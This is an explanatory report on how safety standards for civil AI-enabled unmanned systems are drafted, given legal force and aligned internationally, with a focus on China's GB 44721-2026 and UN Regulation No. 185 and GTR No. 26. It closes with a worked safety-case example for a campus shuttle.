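# Safety standards for AI-enabled unmanned systems: how they are drafted, extended to new machines and aligned with international standards

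## What the standards cover, who writes them and when they bind

An unmanned system is a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or mobile robot that works without a human operator on board or in direct control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, crewless cargo ships and wheeled robots that carry parcels along pavements. Safety standards for these systems are technical documents that specify what the machine must be able to do, within what limits, and how its maker must prove that it meets these requirements. This report covers only civil systems.

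The definition allows a supervisor in a control room to watch several vehicles and help one that gets stuck. Shanghai's October 2026 rules for testing driverless vehicles assign each remote safety officer one vehicle by default and allow up to three with official approval, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, defines autonomous ships in a similar way. Its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) counts a ship as autonomous if its technology can, by design and after verification, control actions without human intervention.

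Cars are harder to classify as unmanned. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. SAE International, a US-based engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request, so the car is unmanned only part of the time. At Level 4 the ADS needs no such person within the conditions its designers set, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. Rule-makers still tend to treat Levels 3 and 4 together, since in both the ADS does all the driving while it is switched on.

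The AI in these machines does three jobs. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead who is drifting left. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, which ordinary control software converts into steering, braking or rudder commands. Engineers used to write much of this as explicit rules. Perception now mostly uses neural networks, which learn from examples, and some developers train a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor signals directly into a driving path.

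### Why standards for human-operated machines are not enough

Traditional road law divides safety between the vehicle and the driver. Vehicle standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection. A licensing examiner watches a person drive, on the assumption that someone who passes can also handle situations the test did not include. In a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the product also does the driving. A braking test still shows that the car stops within a set distance once the brakes come on, but not that the software will notice a child behind a parked van and brake.

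The examiner's assumption does not apply to self-driving vehicles either. People who take a driving test already have years of experience as pedestrians and passengers. A network that performs well on ten thousand recorded crossings can fail on the next one for reasons its developers did not foresee, and inspectors cannot find the fault by reading its millions of numerical weights. A software update can also change how every vehicle in a fleet drives overnight.

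A rule that a warning lamp must be visible from the driver's seat has no clear meaning in a vehicle without one. When the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for ADS in June 2026, it also amended roughly 90 older regulations so they would still apply to these vehicles, including those without traditional controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A driver also serves as the backup when equipment fails, so a machine without one has to bring itself to safety.

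### The basic terms

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a **standard** as a document from a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, and with which compliance is voluntary. For example, carmakers do not have to follow ISO 34503, a text from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on how to describe the conditions an automated driving system (ADS) can handle. A **technical regulation** has the same sort of content, but compliance is mandatory. UN Regulation No. 185, one of the June 2026 texts on automated driving, is a technical regulation in the countries that apply it.

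The documents' names do not follow this distinction. China's "mandatory national standards" and the United States' "Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards" are both technical regulations in the trade treaty's sense. According to an explanatory note in the treaty, a standard may be mandatory or voluntary in the general ISO vocabulary, from which the treaty borrows. This wider usage suits unmanned systems better because their standards often start out voluntary and become binding later.

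An **indicator** is a measurable quantity that testers use to judge one aspect of safety. One example is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. A **threshold** is the value of an indicator that separates a pass from a fail. If a vehicle fails whenever its time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds, the threshold is 1.5 seconds.

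The **operational design domain**, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is designed to operate in. BSI, the British standards body, uses SAE's definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). It includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A shuttle's ODD might be one campus route, in daylight, without snow, at up to 25 km/h. The idea is older than most of the rules that now depend on it. The French transport directorate, DGITM (2022), traced the wording to a 2016 definition from the US Department of Transportation.

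A **minimal risk condition** is the stable state, usually a safe stop, that a system reaches when it cannot continue its task. For example, a car reaches one when it pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops after its user ignores a request to take over. China's 2026 standard requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes while reaching this condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

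**Conformity assessment** means the tests, audits and document reviews that show whether a product meets the requirements. One example is a track test in which an inspector sends a dummy pedestrian across a car's path. Under **type approval**, an authority certifies a product type before sale, so the maker of an approved shuttle model may sell every unit of that design. Under **self-certification**, the manufacturer declares that each product conforms, without a prior official check. The UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, in the version published by the European Commission (2015), describes self-certification as the only generally known alternative to type approval and says authorities may check random samples from the market afterwards. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and the road safety agency later tests some of them and can order recalls.

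### The bodies and the reach of their texts

Only a treaty or statute can give a document legal force, however expert the body that wrote it. Most of the bodies below publish some documents without either.

| Body | Who takes part | A text on unmanned systems | Whom it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | National standards bodies | ISO 34503, on describing an ODD | Nobody, by itself |
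| UN vehicle forum (WP.29) and its working party GRVA | Governments | UN Regulation No. 185 | Countries that apply it and, through their law, manufacturers |
| IMO | Governments | Code for autonomous ships | Nobody yet |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Governments | Annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944 | States, which must comply or notify a difference |
| European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | National bodies; in ETSI, also companies | EN ISO 13482, on personal care robots | Nobody, but it can ease proof under EU law |
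| Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Chinese government | GB 44721-2026, on ADS safety | Anyone who makes, sells or imports the product in China |
| SAE, ASTM International and UL (private, US-based) | Engineers, companies and other interested parties | SAE J3016, on automation levels; ASTM F3411, on remote identification of drones; UL 4600, on arguing that an autonomous product is safe | Nobody, by itself |

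The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries outside Europe also take part, including China, Japan and the United States. GRVA, which deals with automated and connected vehicles, prepares the drafts on driving systems. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) describes the three treaties the forum administers. The 1958 and 1998 agreements cover rules for new vehicles, and the 1997 agreement covers periodic inspection of vehicles in use.

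Whether a UN text is binding depends on the treaty it was made under. UN Regulations come under the 1958 Agreement, and a country that applies one must accept approvals granted by other countries that apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR), made under the 1998 Agreement, binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. That is why the forum adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026, Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. GRVA has since adopted a guidance document that explains both and adds no requirements. The 1958 Agreement does not require a country to run its own type-approval system. Australia is a party but issues no approvals, a point its representative raised at GRVA in January 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

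The IMO can make a code binding by writing it into SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary, but the IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. ICAO's standards apply to states, not manufacturers, and deal mainly with international flights. Most small drones never fly internationally, so national rules govern them.

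### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The simplest way for a government to make a standard binding is to reissue it as mandatory, as China did with its ADS standard in 2026. Otherwise the standard stays voluntary and a law refers to it. The law may allow only products that meet the standard, or it may accept the standard as one way to comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration took the second approach with its rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity, and in 2022 it accepted an ASTM standard as a means of compliance. EU law works similarly. Once the European Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may prove compliance another way, but must then make the full case without that presumption.

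Under trade law, members of the World Trade Organization must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A voluntary ISO standard can therefore shape a country's law even if no engineers from that country helped write the standard.

The draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress published in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the ADS is active, unless it proves that the system was unrelated to them. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the draft's definition of an automated vehicle follows a voluntary terminology standard from 2021. If the draft passes, the wording of that voluntary standard will help determine who faces the penalty.

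Permits and contracts reach fewer people but work faster. Xinjiang's September 2026 road-testing rules require vehicles to record data as the national standard GB 44497-2024 prescribes, so companies must comply to test there. A city that buys driverless shuttles could write UL 4600 into the purchase contract. A company that breaks a permit condition risks losing the permit, while one that breaks a contract is liable only to the other party.

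Voluntary standards can also have legal consequences in China. Under the country's Standardization Law, companies must disclose which standards they follow, including voluntary ones, and they face civil liability if their products fall short of the technical requirements they have disclosed. This account relies on the English text in *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017) from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China.

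### China's GB, GB/T and GB/Z classes

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory. GB, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. Industries, provinces, associations and companies also write standards, but their technical requirements may not be lower than those in the mandatory national standards.

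The law reserves mandatory (GB) standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, environmental safety and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product that fails one. Violations go on the company's credit record and can lead to criminal charges. A ministry cannot make a standard mandatory just by relabelling it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), the measures on mandatory national standards, requires each one to have a named department to supervise it and an existing legal basis for penalising violations. Civil drones, like road vehicles, are subject to mandatory standards. The first for drones, in force since June 2024, covers 17 areas, including electronic fences and remote identification, according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil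 drone industry* (2023).

The state only encourages the use of GB/T standards, though this encouragement has some influence in public procurement and infrastructure. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's general measures on national standards (*国家标准管理办法*, 2022), GB/Z documents are for technology that is still developing.

Automated driving now has texts in all three classes. GB/T 44721-2024 was a recommended standard for ADS safety. On 30 July 2026 China published its mandatory replacement, GB 44721-2026, which covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but excludes automated parking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Until 1 July 2027, manufacturers may follow either standard. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) explained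 that the industry ministry will enforce the new standard through type approval, so a non-compliant model cannot lawfully enter the market.

Independent laboratories will check vehicles against the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 using three GB/T standards for track, road and simulation tests. Although the GB/T standards are formally only recommended, a manufacturer that wants approval has little choice but to prepare for them.

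Documents specifically about learned driving software have even lower status. In November 2026 China's automotive standards committee released six GB/Z drafts for comment, on subjects that include developing and testing end-to-end models and assessing AI risks. These documents would not be binding even after publication. A manufacturer in China must therefore show that its system drives safely enough, but for now it does not have to follow the guidance on how to build and examine the neural network inside it.

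## Running a drafting project from proposal to published text

A drafting project starts with a written case for the standard. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, which sets out the steps common to most standards bodies, proposers must show that the work is necessary, for example because it meets a market need. China requires more for mandatory standards. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's measures, the ministry that wants one must submit a preliminary draft, a survey of existing rules at home and abroad, a budget and a timetable.

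A recommended standard on the same subject already existed, so the case for GB 44721-2026 rested on enforcement. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) cites public concern about the safety of self-driving cars as the reason for making the standard mandatory. The change also affected the drafting, because companies must be able to carry out every technical requirement in a mandatory standard and inspectors must be able to verify it. Wording that was adequate as advice might therefore need a number or a test.

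Next the drafters decide which products the text covers. The recommended standard applied to all passenger and goods vehicles with an ADS, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). The mandatory one covers only Levels 3 and 4 and excludes automated parking. That exclusion is sensible because a car parking itself moves at walking pace near pillars and children, so rules about motorway lane changes are mostly irrelevant to it. The exclusion would leave a gap if no other standard covered parking, but the industry ministry is preparing a separate mandatory one and published a draft in October 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

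The drafters must also define the system and its operational design domain (ODD). A standard for one product, such as a campus shuttle, can fix the ODD itself, but a standard for every automated car has to let it vary, so the standard requires each manufacturer to declare an ODD and adds requirements for particular settings. The Chinese drafters wrote one annex for Level 3 systems on expressways and another for Level 4 systems, according to IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from a Brussels research institute.

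### Hazards as the source of requirements

Each requirement should address a hazard, meaning a way the system could hurt someone. Drafters who don't list the hazards are likely to copy requirements from older standards or from their own companies' existing tests.

Road-vehicle engineers divide hazards by cause, and ISO has standards for each. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, because a sensor or algorithm has reached its limits or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with cyberattack. For a campus shuttle limited to daylight, a short extract from the list might look like this:

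| Cause | What could happen | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The front laser scanner loses power while the shuttle is moving | The system detects the loss and reaches a minimal risk condition within a stated distance | Cut the scanner's power on a test track |
| Performance limit | Low sun washes out the camera image and the software misses a pedestrian | The system detects the poor image and slows until it can stop within the distance it can still see | Repeat the pedestrian test facing a low sun |
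| Misuse | The operator sends the shuttle out after dark | The ADS does not start outside its ODD | Try to start it at night |
| Attack | An outsider sends a forged command to drive on | The system accepts only authenticated commands | Send forged commands |

Engineers usually rank the hazards before they write anything. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Nobody on a driverless shuttle can steer or brake, so the drafters can't lower a hazard's rating by assuming that someone will intervene. A fault that would be tolerable in an ordinary car may therefore need a stronger safeguard.

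Some hazards need no new clause. The drafters can exclude a hazard through the ODD, for example by banning operation in snow, or leave it to another standard. China has separate mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. At the UN, by contrast, Britain proposed in September 2025 to add annexes on both subjects to the driving texts, according to the log of drafting papers kept by GlobalAutoRegs. Either arrangement can work if the drafters record where each hazard is handled. They can then use the record to find gaps, where a hazard has no requirement, and requirements that match no hazard and are probably left over.

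No committee can foresee every hazard for every design and route. An annex to the UN regulation lists typical behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but the regulation leaves the manufacturer to find the hazards specific to its own system.

### The ISO stages and their votes

ISO takes a project through six stages. The codes and the length of the enquiry ballot come from ISO's *Stage codes*, and the levels of agreement from Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course for committee members.

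| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (10) | The committee votes on whether to start | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and enough countries willing to supply experts |
| Preparatory (20) | A working group writes the draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee (30) | The committee's member countries comment | Consensus in the committee |
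| Enquiry (40) | All ISO members comment and vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval (50) | ISO members vote on the final text over 8 weeks | The same thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication (60) | ISO publishes the standard | No vote |

The approval vote takes place only if the committee made technical changes after the enquiry, as Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle* explains.

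Countries that have joined the committee responsible for a draft, called participating members, must vote at the enquiry stage, and all other full ISO members may. Suppose 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, with 17 in favour and 7 against. The draft has more than the 16 votes it needs for a two-thirds majority, but it fails because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. Under ISO rules it then goes back to the committee. Negative votes from countries that took no part in the drafting also count, so a draft can fail even when the committee agrees on it.

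A country that votes no must give technical reasons, while a yes vote cannot carry conditions. This gives the committee something specific to fix.

ISO's deadlines became stricter on 5 October 2026. Every project must now reach approval within 36 months, with at most one extension of up to 12 months for an international standard (ISO, 2026). ISO automatically cancels a project that misses the deadline, which gives drafters a reason to keep their scope small. It also drops a preliminary item, the stage at which a group explores an idea before proposing it, after 24 months without a proposal. The initial ballot, normally 12 weeks, can now take 8, but three years is still a long time for software that changes every few months.

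### The stages of a Chinese mandatory standard

In China, government departments decide at each stage, and no countries vote. The 2020 measures of the State Administration for Market Regulation set out the order:

1. A ministry applies for a project. The national standards authority invites public comments on the proposal for at least 30 days and, if it agrees, issues a project number and a deadline.
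2. A technical committee usually writes the draft, together with a drafting explanation.
3. The ministry publishes both for at least 60 days of comment, or 30 if the matter is urgent. If the draft departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade, the authority also notifies the World Trade Organization.
4. Experts who did not write the draft review it at a meeting and sign the minutes.
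5. The ministry sends an approval draft to the national authority, which checks it, numbers it and issues it.

The ministry normally has two years from the project order to submit the approval draft, and can ask for an extension of up to one year. The authority then has two months to issue the standard. If the technical requirements change greatly along the way, the ministry must consult the public again.

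Outsiders may learn more from the drafting explanation than from the draft itself. The explanation has to give the evidence for the main requirements, compare the draft with foreign rules, describe how major disagreements were handled, and give the reasons for the proposed grace period, including what redesign would cost.

### Two projects side by side

China's standard and the UN texts on automated driving reached their final stages within weeks of each other.

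| Date | GB 44721-2026 | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China publishes the recommended standard GB/T 44721-2024 | Preparatory work continues |
| 10 November 2025 | Project 20256778-Q-339 is under way | Formal drafts of both texts |
| 19–23 January 2026 | | GRVA adopts the drafts and sends them on |
| 12 February | Public draft, open for comment until 13 April | |
| 9–13 March | | Some wording is still in square brackets |
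| 18–22 May | | GRVA makes its last amendments |
| 16 June | Approval draft, open for comment until 24 June | |
| 22–26 June | | WP.29 adopts both texts |
| 30 July | China issues the standard | |
| 1 July 2027 | New vehicle types must comply | |
| Mid-2028 | Already approved models must comply | |

The "Q" in the Chinese project number marks a mandatory standard. The main consultation lasted 60 days, the legal minimum. The June notice concerned the finished text, which Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) labels "Draft for Approval". The 2020 measures do not require this last notice, but the ministry often gives one. Its standard for Level 2 driver assistance had a similar week-long notice in April, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026).

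China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rule was based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions added. The Chinese drafters therefore depended on a text that was still changing, and they published their approval draft six days before the UN session opened. However, Chinese experts could follow the changes by taking part in the UN drafting group, to which China submitted at least a dozen papers in 2025.

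The UN project took far longer. Canada's representative traced it back a decade, to a group on intelligent transport and another on automatic steering, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The 2022 update of a framework document listed the safety topics that future rules should cover. Most of the drafting came later. In 2025 the drafters and related groups produced 278 documents, including lists of open issues and tables of comments on each section.

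Square brackets mark wording that delegations have not yet settled. They let GRVA send the drafts forward in January while experts kept working on the open points. Some brackets only held a place for the regulation's number. The practice still carries a risk because late changes get less scrutiny. In May the experts discovered that the drafting group had left out a paper whose content everyone had agreed on, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The paper, a carmakers' proposal on keeping the data that validate simulations, was last revised in December. The experts corrected the text a month before the vote.

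After both texts were adopted, seven governments and blocs, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked in November 2026 for a mandate to amend them in at least two rounds, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

### How drafting faults show

When a scope is too wide, the draft needs many exceptions and nobody works on some product categories. The UN regulation covers light four-wheeled vehicles as well as cars, buses and lorries. In March 2026, the motorcycle industry's association told WP.29 that its members made no automated vehicles of this kind, and declined to lead work on adapting the related rules. Covering these vehicles early may still make sense, because small delivery vehicles could fall into the same categories. But if drafters can find neither a product nor a volunteer to do the work, they should consider a separate project, as China did for parking.

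Undefined terms often lead to late arguments over what a clause includes. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures asked GRVA to count animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting put the question off until July, after the vote. The phrase "real time" caused similar trouble, and in November a revised draft of the UN guidance document explained that a system driving in real time may also use stored information such as maps.

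Even a compliance date can be unclear. The Chinese draft required already approved models to comply from the thirteenth month after implementation. If July 2027 is the first month, the thirteenth begins on 1 July 2028. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, counted thirteen full months and arrived at 1 August 2028. The first reading fits the wording better, but the drafters could have avoided the ambiguity by giving a calendar date, as a draft on brake assistance in the same consultation did with 1 January 2029.

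A comment period is too short if firms have time to correct the wording but not to test the requirements. A week is not enough for a foreign carmaker to translate the draft, send it to its engineers, perhaps run a trial and agree on a position. The summary of the June draft in Lexis China lists eighteen changes, but they match IGARR's list of changes from the 2024 standard, so a firm that had studied the February draft still had to work out for itself what was new. The earlier 60-day period matters more, and it is double the old minimum of 30 days, according to SESEC. Problems from a rushed consultation tend to appear after publication, in requests for interpretation and in models that miss the start date. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) warned that the tight timetable could raise costs for European companies.

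If one interest dominates a committee, the committee may set thresholds that every member's existing product already passes. The papers submitted to the committee can be an earlier sign of this dominance. For the UN group's December 2025 session, GlobalAutoRegs lists sixteen papers with a named proposer. Nine came from carmakers' and suppliers' associations or from SAE, and seven from governments or the European Commission's research centre. None came from a group that represents pedestrians or cyclists. This count shows who supplied the wording but not who decided on it, because only governments vote at the UN.

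ISO lets outside organisations join a committee without a vote, and the ISO/IEC rules say the committee should treat their comments like those of a national body. In China, the drafting explanation published with a standard must name the drafters and their employers. *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, the explanation for the driving-data recorder standard, names a vehicle research centre, a police research centre, the carmaker Geely, the technology company Baidu and the government's product-defect centre among the project leaders. Police and recall officials have reasons to want complete crash records, even where a manufacturer would prefer to store less.

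## Choosing between fixed limits and a safety case

Once drafters have a list of hazards, they must choose a form for each requirement. A **prescriptive** standard fixes limits or tests. A **goal-based** standard states the result and leaves the means to the designer. A standard can also regulate the manufacturer's own work, by requiring certain processes and a **safety case**, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each form could deal with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van in front of a campus shuttle:

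| Form | Possible clause | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit and test | At 15 km/h, the shuttle stops before it hits a dummy that steps out 4 m ahead | Quick to check, and every laboratory should get the same answer | Covers only the situation in the test |
| Goal | The shuttle avoids any collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid | Covers situations nobody listed | Somebody has to judge what such a driver would do |
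| Process and safety case | The manufacturer looks for places that could hide a pedestrian and shows with evidence that the shuttle handles them | Covers the particular route and design, and later updates | Takes expert time to check, and a well-run process can still produce an unsafe vehicle |

Fixed limits suit self-certification because a manufacturer can run the test, read the result and sign the declaration. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective for this reason, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, pointed out in its comments on the draft global technical regulation (GTR). But engineers can tune a shuttle's software to the particular dummy, van and speed used in the test. A pass is then weak evidence of how the shuttle would react to a child on a scooter between two lorries.

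American commenters often ask for "performance-based" rules, which can mean numerical limits on what a vehicle does or broader goals. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, welcomed the draft GTR as performance-based rather than prescriptive. The carmakers also wanted a performance-based text, but with measurable criteria.

Most standards for unmanned systems need both fixed limits and a safety case. A fixed limit works better where engineers understand the hazard, agree on how to measure it and can find one number that suits every product in scope. Products that must work together also need fixed values. For example, police can read a drone's identification signal only if every drone sends it in a known format. Goals and a safety case work better for hazards that vary with the route or the design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)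 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, combines the two by supplementing tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation. A standard that uses both should state that passing the fixed test does not by itself satisfy the goal. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose shuttle stops for a dummy 4 m away could ignore its own evidence that people on the route often step out 3 m away.

### From lane-keeping limits to the whole driving task

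UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Few kinds of danger arise under these conditions, mainly a car cutting in, a car braking ahead and an obstacle in the lane, so the drafters could write fixed limits for them. At 60 km/h, for instance, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the one in front.

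Even in this narrow setting, the drafters could not set a numerical limit for every condition. For conditions that the collision paragraphs do not specify, the text in the legal database Lexploria requires the car to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

In the 2026 texts that catch-all became the general rule. Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 apply to automated driving on any kind of road, and nobody could list every situation that a driverless taxi will meet in a city. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise says that the GTR has no single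 bright-line measure of performance.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

### The core duties in the two UN texts

The two texts have the same technical foundation, but their paragraph numbers differ. The safety case is in paragraph 5.3 of the GTR and paragraph 7.3 of the regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) shows. The paragraph numbers below come from the January 2026 draft of the GTR, which the American commenters used.

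The general requirement, in paragraph 3.1, is that the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. A system can meet the second condition but not the first. For example, a fleet might drive better than careful people on most days and still pose an unreasonable risk if one faulty update could make every vehicle miss red lights on the same morning.

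"Unreasonable risk" also means different things to different readers. Engineers tend to treat it as a level they can estimate before sale. US law makes it part of the definition of vehicle safety, and the authorities mostly decide what is unreasonable after a defect is found, as the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) noted in its comments on the draft. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to understand one another. A drafter who uses the phrase should therefore define it.

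The careful driver is one of several possible benchmarks. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales also considered "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident" and "safer than the average human driver". Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could beat it while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. The UN texts do not define the careful driver in numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposed entry for the UN guidance document that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea. No approach would be presumed better than another.

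The more specific duties depend on the situation:

- **Nominal situations** are ordinary traffic with the system working normally. The ADS must obey traffic rules, detect and respond to other road users, give way to priority vehicles such as ambulances and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Its driving "shall not cause collisions" (paragraph 4.1.2.1).
- **Critical situations** are those in which a collision is close. The ADS must try to avoid it or reduce the harm. After a collision the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs otherwise.
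- **Failure situations** arise when part of the system stops working. The ADS must respond safely, if necessary by reaching what the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition", their name for a minimal risk condition.

In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, slowing down beside the parked van is a nominal duty. When the pedestrian steps out, the situation becomes critical, and if the front camera fails at that moment, the failure duties apply as well.

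The texts also distinguish between features that rely on a person to take over and features that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, lists these as ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. With an ADSF-1 feature, the system must keep checking that the person is awake and correctly seated. SAE proposed a clarification in April 2026 because a draft of the guidance suggested that one type could meet a lower standard for stopping. According to SAE's paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle with either type must aim to stop in a safe place after it leaves its ODD.

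### The management system and the safety case

A **safety management system** is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to manage safety from design until the vehicle leaves service. The GTR requires processes for managing risk (paragraph 5.1.3) and for passing safety requirements on to suppliers (5.1.4.2), and an auditor checks that the manufacturer follows them (6.1). For the parked van, the auditor might ask who decides that a near miss on the road needs a software change, and ask to see the records of the last such decision.

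The safety case for a particular driving feature describes the system, sets out the safety concept and then argues that the feature is safe. Its reasoning has the three parts that *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes: claims, which state what is true of the system; evidence, such as test results, analyses and software inspections; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claims. Authors split each claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence directly to each.

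Carmakers have used such arguments for some time, but for a narrower purpose. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the industry group MISRA, notes that the group's 2019 guidelines covered only the argument ISO 26262 requires, which concerns faults. A safety case for an automated driving system must also cover bad driving by a system that is working without faults.

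Under the GTR, an independent reviewer reviews the safety case (5.3.4) and the authority's assessor examines it (6.3). The assessor can add confirmatory tests, though each country that uses the GTR decides whether to run them. In June 2026 the drafters strengthened the section on failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment under which the safety case describes how the feature responds to failures, for example by using backup equipment or withdrawing some automated functions.

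### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a campus shuttle with a top speed of 25 km/h that operates in daylight. Vans often park along the route. All the figures in this example are invented.

The top claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The argument starts from the stopping distance *d*, which depends on the speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes act and the deceleration *a*:

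*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 8.3 m to stop from 25 km/h. If somebody appeared 4 m ahead, it would hit them at almost 24 km/h. From 15 km/h it needs only 3.8 m and would stop in time. The manufacturer therefore programs the shuttle to slow to 15 km/h beside parked vans. It also divides the top claim of the safety case into five smaller ones.

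| Claim | Evidence | Where an assessor would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle slows to 15 km/h before it reaches a parked van | Logs of 2,000 passes on the route | Do the logs include lorries, skips and hedges, which hide people just as well? |
| The brakes act within 0.5 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view | 300 track runs with adult and child dummies, and simulations | Does the clock start when a foot appears or when the whole body does? |
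| The shuttle decelerates at 5 m/s² | Brake tests on dry asphalt | What happens on wet leaves, or to a passenger who is standing? |
| If someone appears less than 4 m ahead, the shuttle does at least as well as a careful driver | A survey of how people cross on campus, and a simulated human driver | Who chose the simulated driver's speed and reaction time? |
| The other claims stay true after software updates | The release procedure and the test report for the current version | Did the engineers repeat the track runs after the last update, or only the simulations? |

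An assessor could begin with the arithmetic, because the margin is only 20 cm. The shuttle needs almost 4.7 m to stop if the delay is 0.7 seconds, and about 4.6 m if wet leaves cut the deceleration to 3.5 m/s². Either change would take it past the claimed 4 m, so the manufacturer needs to lower the speed or provide evidence that the shuttle can stop within 4 m in poor conditions.

Even if the shuttle stopped in all 300 track runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure assumes that the runs are a fair sample of real encounters, but 300 runs with the same two dummies are little evidence of whether the shuttle would stop for a person in a wheelchair or behind an open umbrella.

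Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance but might throw passengers to the floor. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, lists hard braking as one of the ways a low-speed automated vehicle can harm the people inside it. A safety case that covers only the risk to the pedestrian could leave out this conflict.

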